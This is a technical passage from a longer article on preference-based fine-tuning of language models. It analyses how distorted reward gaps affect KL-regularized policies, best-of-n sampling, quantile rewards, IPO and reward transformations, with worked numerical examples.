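Signs are enough here, though the order of responses is not enough for a KL-regularized policy, because the algorithm compares policies, and a policy is a probability distribution over responses. In the running example, a batch of three b's and a batch of one a and two c's both have an average reward of 1, so labelers would be evenly split. Under the rewards 2, 1.9 and 0, the averages would be 1.9 and 0.67. The order of such mixtures therefore determines the ratio of the gaps between rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version for sequences of actions, using von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that preferences between lotteries determine a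 utility function up to a constant and a positive factor.

When labelers compare single outputs instead of batches, the majority can prefer the policy with the lower expected reward. For example, a policy that answers a 35% of the time and c otherwise has a higher expected reward than one that always answers b, 1.05 against 1, but b wins 51.7% of single comparisons. More votes would only confirm the wrong answer. Larger batches help because their average rewards are closer to the expected rewards. *Sign-SZPO* shows that the smallest difference in expected reward that labelers can reliably detect shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{D}$. But as the paper acknowledges, people may not be good at judging whether 50 answers are better on average than 50 others.

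The convergence guarantee is for a stationary point, where small changes of the parameters no longer help, and not for the best policy. After $T$ rounds, the expected size of the remaining gradient is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{F'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of parameters, $H$ the length of an episode, $F'(0)$ the slope of the link at zero and $\varepsilon_D$ the smallest detectable difference. For a model with a billion parameters, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 32,000, so the bound says little about large language models. The experiments used small networks controlling simulated robots, with $N = D = 1$. On one task, changing the true link from logistic to linear reduced the final return of Sign-SZPO from 1,589 to 1,542. A similar algorithm that converts win rates to reward differences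 with an assumed logistic link fell from 1,734 to 1,346. When its assumption was right, it had done slightly better than Sign-SZPO.

The method also maximizes expected reward with no KL penalty, and adding one with a fixed $\beta$ would not be straightforward. The algorithm would have to check whether a gain in reward exceeds $\beta$ times the increase in divergence. This requires the absolute size of the gain, but a vote on which batch is better gives only its sign, and no comparison can determine the size when the link is unknown.

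## Calculating what a distorted reward costs the KL-regularized policy

Using a reward with the right order but the wrong gaps in the KL-regularized objective still produces a policy with a higher average true reward than the reference policy. Nishimori and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 1, assuming that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and that the responses aren't all equally good.

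Their shortest proof uses a covariance. They wrote it for DPO-style training, but it covers the two-stage procedure as well. Let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of a response. The average of $w$ under the reference policy is 1, because the new probabilities sum to one. The gain in expected true reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^* w] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r^*, w).$$

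For the KL-regularized policy, $w = e^{r/\beta}/Z$, which increases with the fitted reward $r$. If $r$ ranks the responses as $r^*$ does, a response with a higher true reward also has a higher $w$. To see that the covariance is then positive, draw two responses $y$ and $y'$ independently from the reference policy and write it as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r^*, w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r^*(y)-r^*(y'))\,(w(y)-w(y'))\big].$$

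Whenever the true rewards differ, both brackets have the same sign. No pair contributes a negative amount, and at least one pair contributes a positive one.

This form also gives each pair's contribution to the gain. In the running example, the true rewards of 3, 1 and 0 raise expected reward by 1.40, of which 0.30 comes from separating a from b. The rewards 2, 1.9 and 0 raise it by 0.66, and the same pair contributes only 0.01. The proof also allows ties, as long as the fitted reward separates at least one pair of responses with unequal true rewards and reverses none. The hinge loss's scores of 1, 1 and 0 would therefore still raise expected reward.

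The theorem sets no minimum for the gain. If we shrink the true rewards to 0.03, 0.01 and 0, the order stays the same, but expected reward rises by less than 0.01. A lower KL coefficient would fix that case, but not the following one. Suppose the best of three responses has a true reward of 3 and a reference probability of 0.001, and the other two have true rewards of 0.01 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.399 and 0.6. A reward model that scores them 2, 1.999 and 0 ranks them correctly. With a KL budget of 0.77, its policy raises expected true reward from 0.007 to 0.017. Optimizing the true rewards with the same budget would have raised it to 0.54.

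The guarantee also covers only expected reward, not the KL penalty. Suppose a, b and c had true rewards of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and a developer trained on rewards of 3, 1 and 0 with $\beta = 1$. Expected true reward would rise from 0.06 to 0.20, but the policy's KL divergence from the reference would be 0.77. The regularized objective would therefore fall from 0.06 under the reference policy to −0.57.

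### The exact cost

The true regularized objective of any policy equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $Z$ and $\pi^*$ belong to the true reward. This is the identity that gave the closed form of the KL-regularized policy. The first term is the best achievable value, so the loss from using any other policy is

$$\text{loss} = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the cost in this form. Dymetman (2026) derives the underlying decomposition in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, using little more than the fact that KL divergence is never negative. He notes that machine learning researchers know it as the evidence lower bound and physicists as the variational free energy principle.

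In the running example, the joint minimizer of the hinge loss is 2, 1, 0. With $\beta = 1$, these rewards lead to a policy that gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.343, 0.379 and 0.279. Its expected true reward is 1.41 and its divergence from the reference is 0.30, so its objective is 1.11, which is 0.12 below the optimal policy's 1.23. For the rewards 2, 1.9, 0, the expected true reward is 1.26 and the divergence is 0.37, so the gap is 0.34. Computing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ directly gives the same two gaps.

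The order of the divergence's arguments matters because the divergence averages over the distorted policy's responses. The loss is large when that policy often gives a response that the optimal one would almost never give, so overestimating a rare bad response can do far more damage than underestimating it. For example, suppose a fourth response has a true reward of 0 and a reference probability of one in a million. If the reward model scores it −20 and gets everything else right, the loss is less than a millionth. If the model scores it 20 instead, the policy gives that response 99.3% of the time and the loss is 14.9.

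*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) uses a version of the identity for multi-step decisions. The loss is $\beta$ times the sum of the per-step divergences, averaged over the states the distorted policy reaches. For a language model, each step is a token. If the next-token probabilities differ from the optimal ones by an average divergence of 0.001, the loss over a 500-token answer is $0.5\beta$.

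Their results also fit the asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates. They study two learning algorithms that work from a fixed dataset, one of which deliberately underestimates values where the data are thin. The guarantee for the plain version contains the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With five steps and $\beta = 1$, that is about $10^{13}$. The guarantee for the pessimistic version has no such factor. (These are upper bounds, so the plain algorithm may do much better than its guarantee.)

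### A bound from the reward error

The exact formula requires the optimal policy, which nobody knows in practice. A bound on the reward error is sometimes easier to come by. Let $e(y) = r(y) - r^*(y)$ be the error on each response. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{-e(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi$ is the distorted policy. Substituting this into the loss gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\exp\Big(-\frac{e(y)-\bar e}{\beta}\Big)\Big],$$

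where $\bar e$ is the average error under $\pi$. Expressions of this kind are the subject of Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability. It states that if a variable $X$ with mean $\mu$ always lies in an interval of width $R$, then $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{s(X-\mu)}] \le s^2R^2/8$ for any number $s$. Here $s = -1/\beta$ and $R$ is the range of the error, meaning the largest error minus the smallest, so

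$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{R^2}{8\beta}.$$

The 8 comes from bounding a variance and integrating twice. The second derivative of the logarithm with respect to $s$ is the variance of the error under the policies that arise as the reward is gradually corrected from $r$ to $r^*$. Because the error lies in an interval of width $R$, its variance is at most $R^2/4$, and integrating twice brings in another factor of one half.

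For the hinge loss's rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the errors are −1, 0 and 0, so the range is 1 and the bound is 0.125. The actual loss is close to the bound, at 0.120, because only a has an error and its probability goes from 34% to 59% as we correct the reward, so the variance of the error stays near its maximum throughout. For the rewards 2, 1.9 and 0, the errors are −1, 0.9 and 0, so the range is 1.9 and the bound is 0.45, while the actual loss is 0.34.

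Only the range of the error matters because a constant added to every reward cancels. But the range covers all possible responses, including absurd ones, so for a language model it may be enormous. The loss is also at most $R$, which is a tighter bound when $R$ exceeds $8\beta$. The distorted policy is optimal for the fitted reward, so switching to it from $\pi^*$ can't lower the fitted objective. The true objective can therefore fall by at most the difference between the two policies' average errors, which is at most $R$. For the rare response with a score of 20, the quadratic bound is 50, the second bound is 20 and the true loss is 14.9.

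When the errors are small compared with $\beta$, the loss is approximately

$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(e)}{2\beta},$$

so errors half as large cost about a quarter as much. This has consequences for how much data a learner needs. Estimation errors typically shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ samples, and squaring them gives a loss that shrinks as $1/n$. As Hao and colleagues recount, several groups have proved guarantees of this kind since 2025. To come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, a learner with a KL penalty needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon$, where learners without one typically need $1/\epsilon^2$.

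However, more data won't remove an error that comes from the model or the loss function. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose class of reward functions doesn't contain the true reward. It measures the mismatch by $\zeta$, the largest error that the best function in the class makes on any response. Since errors between $-\zeta$ and $\zeta$ have a range of at most $2\zeta$, the bound above limits what the policy loses by using that function to $\zeta^2/(2\beta)$. The error from an unsuitable loss function also persists. Even with unlimited comparisons, the hinge loss still gives rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the policy loses 0.12.

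### What retuning the KL coefficient can repair

So far $\beta$ has been 1 for every reward function. In practice, a developer would probably notice that the hinge loss's policy had moved only 0.30 from the reference, and would lower $\beta$ until the divergence reached the intended 0.77. The table shows the result of doing this for each set of rewards.

| Fitted rewards | Loss function | True reward at $\beta=1$ | Loss at $\beta=1$ | $\beta$ for a KL of 0.77 | True reward at that $\beta$ |
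|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | logistic | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5, 0.5, 0 | exponential | 1.19 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1.01, 0.36, 0 | squared | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 2, 1, 0 | hinge | 1.41 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 1.98 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | none (order only) | 1.26 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1.53 |

The exponential loss distorts only the reward's scale, so retuning removes the entire shortfall. The squared loss distorts the scale a lot and the shape a little. Before retuning, its policy falls short of the optimum by almost as much as the policy trained on rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0. After retuning, the squared-loss policy is practically optimal, while the other policy recovers only 1.53 of the possible 2.00.

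Retuning can even increase the harm from a shape error. At a KL of 0.77, the rewards 2, 1.9, 0 put 69% of the probability on b and only 28% on a. The objective with $\beta = 1$ is then $1.53 - 0.77 = 0.76$, which is lower than the 0.89 the same rewards gave before retuning. The extra divergence mostly made b more likely, which raised the expected reward by less than it raised the KL penalty.

One can also ask for the coefficient that maximizes the true objective, without fixing the KL in advance. Write $\beta'$ for the coefficient used with the fitted reward and $\beta$ for the one in the true objective. Setting the derivative of the true objective to zero gives

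$$\frac{\beta}{\beta'} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r^*, r)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r)}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of a regression of the true reward on the fitted one, with each response weighted by its probability under the policy. Tuning the coefficient thus amounts to choosing the best single factor by which to multiply the fitted rewards. The shape error is the part the regression can't explain, and when the residuals are small, the loss it causes is about their variance divided by $2\beta$. For the hinge loss's rewards, the slope is 1.64 and the best coefficient is 0.61. Using that coefficient reduces the loss from 0.120 to 0.022, close to the 0.0225 given by the variance formula. For the rewards 2, 1.9 and 0, the best coefficient is about 1.2, and it reduces the loss only from 0.342 to 0.335.

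Tuning $\beta$ therefore corrects errors in the reward's scale but not in its shape. This may explain part of Tang and colleagues' finding that different losses did about equally well on summarization once they had tuned $\beta$ for each. If common losses differ mainly in scale on typical data, tuning would remove most of the difference between them. Comparisons of losses at a single $\beta$ are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nishimori and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for every method in their language-model experiments, so a loss might have outperformed the others because its scale happened to suit that value.

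A shape error matters less when the KL penalty is very weak. As $\beta$ approaches zero, every policy concentrates on its top-ranked response, so getting the order right is enough. But this requires a large divergence from the reference. With rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, the policy gives response $a$ 98% of the time only at $\beta = 0.02$, where its divergence is about 2.2, nearly three times the budget in the table.

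### Many prompts and one coefficient

A developer normally uses the same $\beta$ for all prompts, so a fitted reward that multiplies the reward gaps by different factors on different prompts harms the policy even if it makes no other error.

To see how large the damage can be, take two equally common prompts, each with the three responses, true rewards and reference probabilities of the running example. The fitted reward is 3, 1, 0 on the first prompt and 9, 3, 0 on the second. The average KL budget is again 0.77. With the true rewards, both prompts would use 0.77 and earn 2.00. With the fitted ones, the developer reaches the budget at $\beta = 2.11$, and the result is quite uneven:

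| | KL divergence | Probability of a | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.14 | 28% | 1.15 |
| Second prompt | 1.39 | 79% | 2.52 |
| Average | 0.77 | 54% | 1.84 |

The second prompt takes nine tenths of the KL budget, and average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.84 because KL has diminishing returns. If a policy is optimal for the true reward with coefficient $b$, a small increase in its divergence raises reward by $b$ times that increase. On the first prompt, the policy is optimal for the true rewards with a coefficient of 2.11. On the second, the tripled rewards reduce the effective coefficient to 0.70. Moving 0.01 of divergence from the second prompt to the first would therefore gain about 0.021 in reward on the first and lose 0.007 on the second. At the true optimum, a small increase in divergence raises reward by the same amount on every prompt, so no such move helps.

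No common $\beta$ can fix this. Allowing each prompt a divergence of 0.77 would fix this example, but it would be a poor general rule because prompts differ in how much the true reward depends on the answer. On a prompt with true rewards of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, a divergence of 0.77 would raise expected reward by only 0.14, and the developer would do better to use most of that divergence on other prompts.

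Uneven stretching can easily arise. Bradley–Terry rewards are in units of the labelers' noise, so labelers who are three times as consistent about arithmetic as about poetry will produce gaps three times as large for arithmetic, even if the answers differ equally in quality. The sigmoid loss can cause the same problem even when labelers are equally consistent on every topic, because it pushes the scores for every prompt toward the limits of the allowed range. A prompt where the choice of answer matters little may then end up with gaps as wide as one where it matters a lot.

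### Transforming the reward or changing the regularizer

Calling a changed gap an error presupposes that the developer wants exactly this KL penalty. With a different penalty, the same change might be correct. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, work out an example with the two directions of the KL divergence. The penalty used so far, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is called the reverse KL. Swapping the arguments gives the forward KL, and the objective becomes

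$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must not help. The benefit of a little more probability on $y$ is $r(y) + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, so this sum has to equal the same number $\lambda$ for every response. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\beta}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

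where $\lambda$ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. A reverse-KL policy for some other reward $\tilde r$ would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta}$. The two policies are equal if

$$\tilde r(y) = -\beta\log\big(\lambda - r(y)\big) + \text{constant}.$$

So regularizing with the forward KL gives the same policy as transforming the reward and keeping the reverse KL. The transformation has positive slope $\beta/(\lambda - r)$, so it preserves the order of rewards. The slope grows with $r$, so the transformation also stretches the gaps between high rewards relative to those between low rewards.

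In the running example with $\beta = 1$, $\lambda$ is 3.149, and the forward-KL policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.670, 0.140 and 0.191. This is the same as the reverse-KL policy for rewards of 3.05, 0.38 and 0, so the a–b gap is seven times the b–c gap instead of twice. Under the reverse-KL objective, this is a shape error with a loss of 0.03. A developer who wanted the forward KL would consider this policy optimal and the usual reverse-KL policy distorted.

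Zhang and Ba extend the result to the family of $f$-divergences, which have the form $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(w(y))$ for a convex function $f$ and the ratio $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With such a penalty, the optimal policy satisfies

$$r(y) = \beta f'(w(y)) + \lambda.$$

The marginal penalty for making a response more likely when it already has $w$ times its reference probability is $\beta f'(w)$. For the reverse KL, this penalty rises with the logarithm of $w$. For the forward KL it is $-\beta/w$, which levels off for large $w$ and falls without limit as $w$ approaches zero. This is why the forward-KL policy raises the probability of a so much and yet gives c more probability than the reverse-KL policy does. For the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, with $f(w) = (w-1)^2$, the penalty rises linearly. In the running example, this divergence gives the same policy as the reverse KL with rewards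 1.15, 0.54 and 0, whose two gaps are nearly equal, much like those of the hinge loss.

Conversely, an order-preserving distortion of the reward on a single prompt is equivalent to a change of regularizer. If the fitted reward preserves the order of the responses and gives equally good responses equal scores, the ratio $w$ increases with the true reward. The resulting policy is then optimal for the true reward under a regularizer with some increasing $f'$.

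Training on rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 for responses a, b and c multiplies their probabilities by 2.21, 2.00 and 0.30. For these ratios to be optimal under the true rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the marginal penalty would have to rise by 1 between the ratios 0.30 and 2.00, and by 2 between 2.00 and 2.21. Under the reverse KL, it rises by 1.9 and 0.1. Training on the distorted rewards is therefore like training on the true ones with a penalty that almost prevents any response from becoming more than about twice as likely as before. Hardly anyone would choose that penalty when the best response starts at 10%. Other transformations of the reward correspond to more sensible penalties, and developers sometimes apply them on purpose.

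Some experiments suggest that a different regularizer can improve results. Zhang and Ba trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with the help of a search engine. Its average score over seven datasets was 36.4% with their reverse-KL penalty and 42.3% with the forward KL. But the reverse KL reached 42.5% once they added a term that shifts probability away from the most likely tokens, so the advantage may come more from keeping the outputs varied than from the forward KL itself. They applied the penalty to each token separately and let the reference policy change during training, whereas the equivalence above concerns whole responses and a fixed reference.

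Because $\lambda$ depends on the prompt, the forward KL corresponds to a separate reward transformation for each prompt. Suppose a second prompt has the same reference probabilities but true rewards of 3, 3 and 0. Then $\lambda$ is 3.48, and a response with a true reward of 3 gets a transformed reward 1.98 higher than a response with a true reward of 0. On the first prompt, the same difference was 3.05. A developer who applied one fixed transformation to all rewards would therefore get a different policy from the one the forward KL produces.

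## Choosing an optimizer or a transformation of the reward

If a loss recovers only the correct order of responses, a developer can avoid many of these problems by choosing an optimizer that uses only that order. The simplest is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. An increasing transformation of the reward doesn't change which response scores highest, so it doesn't change the output, even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt.

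### The policy behind best-of-n sampling

Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a response drawn from the reference policy scores no higher than $y$. This is the quantile of $y$, its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. If ties never occur, the system returns $y$ when it draws $y$ and the other $n-1$ draws all score lower, so

$$\pi_n(y) = n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,F(y)^{n-1} = n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(n-1)\log F(y)}.$$

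The right-hand side has the form of a KL-regularized policy with reward $\log F(y)$, KL coefficient $1/(n-1)$ and normalizer $Z = 1/n$.

The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average of $\log n + (n-1)\log F(y)$ over the returned responses. Quantiles of reference draws are uniform between 0 and 1, and the log of the largest of n such numbers averages $-1/n$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

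The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.64 for best-of-4 and 3.17 for best-of-64. The returned response outscores a fresh draw from the reference policy with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 80% for best-of-4. No policy with a divergence of 0.64 can outscore a fresh draw more than 80.4% of the time, so best-of-4 is almost optimal by this measure.

Many papers treated the KL formula as exact for language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is only an upper bound when the number of possible responses is finite. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the formula is exact when scores are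 continuous and no two responses share a score. The formula can be far off for yes-or-no questions, but it is usually close for long answers. If no response has a probability above one in a million, Beirami and colleagues' bound on the error for best-of-64 is 0.008.

In the running example, the quantiles of a, b and c are 1, 0.9 and 0.6. With so few responses, the chance that best-of-$n$ returns $y$ is $F(y)^n$ minus the $n$th power of the chance that a sampled response scores strictly lower than $y$. Best-of-4 therefore returns a, b and c with probabilities 0.344, 0.527 and 0.130. The expected true reward is 1.56 and the KL divergence is 0.52, whether the reward model scores the three responses 3, 1, 0 or 2, 1.9, 0.

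At the same divergence, the KL-regularized policy earns 1.73 with the true rewards but only 1.38 when the reward model assigns 2, 1.9 and 0. Best-of-4 therefore earns less than the KL-regularized policy if the reward gaps are right and more if they are badly wrong. But best-of-4 needs a strict order. If the reward model scores a and b equally, as a model trained with the hinge loss can when responses are close, best-of-4 picks between them at random and earns 1.31.

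The method also requires generating n responses per answer, and n must be larger when the best response is rare. Returning response a 90% of the time takes 22 samples. Developers can do this sampling once, rather than for every answer, by fine-tuning the model on the selected responses, as Meta did for Llama 2.

### When order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to be correct up to an increasing transformation. Its purpose is to find good responses, and an increasing transformation changes the preference probabilities but not which response is best. They say this is enough for sampling-based optimization and for contextual bandits, in which a learner picks one action for each situation.

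The argument is correct for best-of-n and any other method that only sorts responses, and for a bandit that can choose the best action in every situation separately. It fails when the policy has to trade reward on one prompt for reward on another. Suppose a small model must use the same style on two equally common prompts. The terse style gets a reward of 3 on one and 0 on the other, while the chatty style gets 1 on both. Terse is better on average, 1.5 against 1. If the reward model turns 3, 1, 0 into 2, 1.9, 0, it preserves their order, but terse now averages 1 and chatty 1.9, so the developer picks the chatty style.

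The argument also fails for the KL-regularized policy, which is the target of most RLHF training. The claim in the paper's abstract is too broad because it covers downstream optimization in general.

Sun and colleagues use the argument to justify a simpler way of fitting rewards. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the opponent, and use the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. In the running example, this gives gaps of 2.70 and 1.37. Their ratio is 1.97, close to the true ratio of 2, so even the KL-regularized policy would be nearly right after tuning $\beta$.

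The classifier's ranking depends on responses meeting similar opponents. If we add a response d with a true reward of 2, and labelers compare d only with a, and b only with c, then d wins 27% of the time and b wins 73%. The classifier therefore ranks b above d, although d is better. The logistic loss can't compare b with d on such data either, unless the model generalizes from other prompts, but it counts a defeat by a strong opponent less heavily than a defeat by a weak one.

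Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees with the labels often enough will mostly agree with the true order. The proof requires agreement above 85%, which is hard to reach when labelers are noisy. In the running example, even the true reward agrees with only 85.5% of labels, and at that level the guarantee covers at most about 3% of reward gaps.

### Replacing the reward by its quantile

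Some developers want to train a policy instead of sampling many answers every time, but don't trust the sizes of their reward gaps. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each reward with its quantile $F(y)$, then optimizes the usual KL-regularized objective. Strictly increasing transformations of the reward don't change the quantiles, so the resulting policy depends only on the order of responses and on the reference policy.

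The change also solves a computational problem. In the closed form of the KL-regularized policy, $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ equals $r(y) - \beta\log Z$, which would be a convenient regression target for each response if $Z$ were known. DPO avoids $Z$ by working with pairs. Since $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, one could try to estimate it from samples, but rare high rewards dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples. Quantiles of continuous scores are uniform, and for them the average is simply

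$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1).$$

QRPO uses squared error to fit $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio to $F(y) - \beta\log Z$, one response at a time. At $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77, so the policy should raise the probability of only the top 23% of reference responses and lower that of the rest.

Using the logarithm of the quantile $u$ as the reward would give the best-of-n policy exactly, with $n = 1/\beta + 1$. For small $\beta$ the plain quantile gives almost the same policy, because nearly all the probability then goes to quantiles close to 1, where $\log u \approx u - 1$. At $\beta = 0.01$ its divergence is 3.61, compared with 3.63 for best-of-101. At $\beta = 0.1$ the difference is larger, with a divergence of 1.30 compared with 1.49 for best-of-11.

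The developer gives up any information about how much better one response is than another, because the gap between two quantiles measures only the fraction of reference responses that fall between them. In the running example, the a–b gap is 0.1 and the b–c gap is 0.3, although the true a–b gap is larger than the true b–c gap. At a KL of 0.77, the quantile policy achieves a reward of 1.81 instead of 2.00.

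Quantiles also discard differences in scale between prompts. True rewards of 0.03, 0.01 and 0 have the same quantiles as 3, 1 and 0, so the policy moves as far from the reference on a prompt where the choice hardly matters as on one where it matters much more. However, uneven stretching does not affect quantiles. When the fitted gaps on one of two identical prompts were three times too large, raw rewards gave an average true reward of 1.84. Quantiles would give slightly less, 1.81 on both prompts. But if the stretching were extreme, a policy trained on raw rewards would use nearly the whole KL budget on one prompt, and its average true reward would be only about 1.6.

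Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform shape may not suit every task. They also note that quantiles become less informative once the policy is much better than the reference, because most of the policy's responses then rank near 1. They suggest updating the reference policy and repeating the process.

The closest comparison in the experiments is with REBEL, which fits differences in log-ratios to differences in raw rewards, also by squared error. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers and a correction removes the advantage of longer ones. The last row gives the average share of test cases passed on LeetCode programming problems.

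| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

QRPO beats REBEL in every row, so discarding the raw reward gaps did no visible harm. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using quantiles, because QRPO also learns from single responses, whereas REBEL needs pairs. And on Magpie-Air, the best QRPO models estimated each quantile from a single response sampled from the reference policy, so the estimate is either 0 or 1 and shows only whether the training response beat that sample.

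### Optimizing the probability of winning

A quantile is the chance of beating a reference response when the judge never makes mistakes. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed, uses the chance that actual labelers would prefer the response. Their general objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

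where $\mu$ is a fixed policy that supplies the opponents and $\Psi$ is a non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, each term equals $r^*(y) - r^*(y')$. The opponent's reward averages to a constant, which leaves the ordinary KL-regularized objective. IPO takes $\Psi(p) = p$ instead. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, the optimal policy is then

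$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]\Big).$$

IPO's reward is the average win probability. This doesn't require a latent reward behind labelers' choices, so the objective makes sense even when preferences form a cycle. For training, IPO turns the objective into the squared loss with the policy's log-ratios in place of rewards, which pulls the winner's lead in log-ratio toward $1/(2\beta)$.

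The average depends on the opponents. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the IPO reward with opponents drawn from the reference policy. In the running example, this gives a, b and c rewards of 0.886, 0.601 and 0.385, and the a–b gap is 1.33 times the b–c gap. If all three responses are equally common as opponents, the ratio is 1.84. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a better response has a higher win probability against any opponent, so the choice of opponents doesn't change the order. Without that model, it can. In Xing's example, where A narrowly beats both B and C but B beats C easily, IPO favors A when most opponents are B, and B when most opponents are C. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this dependence using an explicit formula for the IPO policy in terms of the preference probabilities, the sampling strategy and the reference policy.

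Azar and colleagues' main argument for IPO is that as a preference probability approaches 1, its log-odds go to infinity, so the gap in reward overwhelms the KL penalty, however large $\beta$ is. If a's true reward were 10 instead of 3, the KL-regularized policy at $\beta = 1$ would choose a with probability 99.9% instead of 59%. IPO uses win probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so its policy moves much less. With $\beta$ set for a KL of 0.77 on the original rewards, the probability of a under IPO rises from 57% to 68%.

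The KL-regularized policy's larger move is correct if labelers really do prefer a by such a margin and the Bradley–Terry reward is what the developer values. But with one label per pair, every observed win rate is 0 or 1, even for pairs on which labelers are almost evenly split. DPO can then keep lowering its loss indefinitely by pushing the losing response's probability toward zero. A separate reward model often underfits such labels, which limits this effect. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* reports Azar and colleagues' observation that DPO loses this regularization by dropping the reward model.

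IPO's finite target keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses from growing without bound, but it controls only that ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both probabilities can still drift together, far from their values under the reference policy.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the Bradley–Terry reward model but transform its output before optimizing. Their goal is a policy that produces the responses the reference policy would give if it gave only good ones. By Bayes' rule, this policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ times the probability that $y$ is good. An exponent $1/\beta$ on that probability controls how strongly the policy favors good responses.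 Matching this with the closed form of the KL-regularized policy shows that the reward must be the log of the probability that $y$ is good.

They count a response as good if a labeler would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the required reward is

$$u(y) = \log\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

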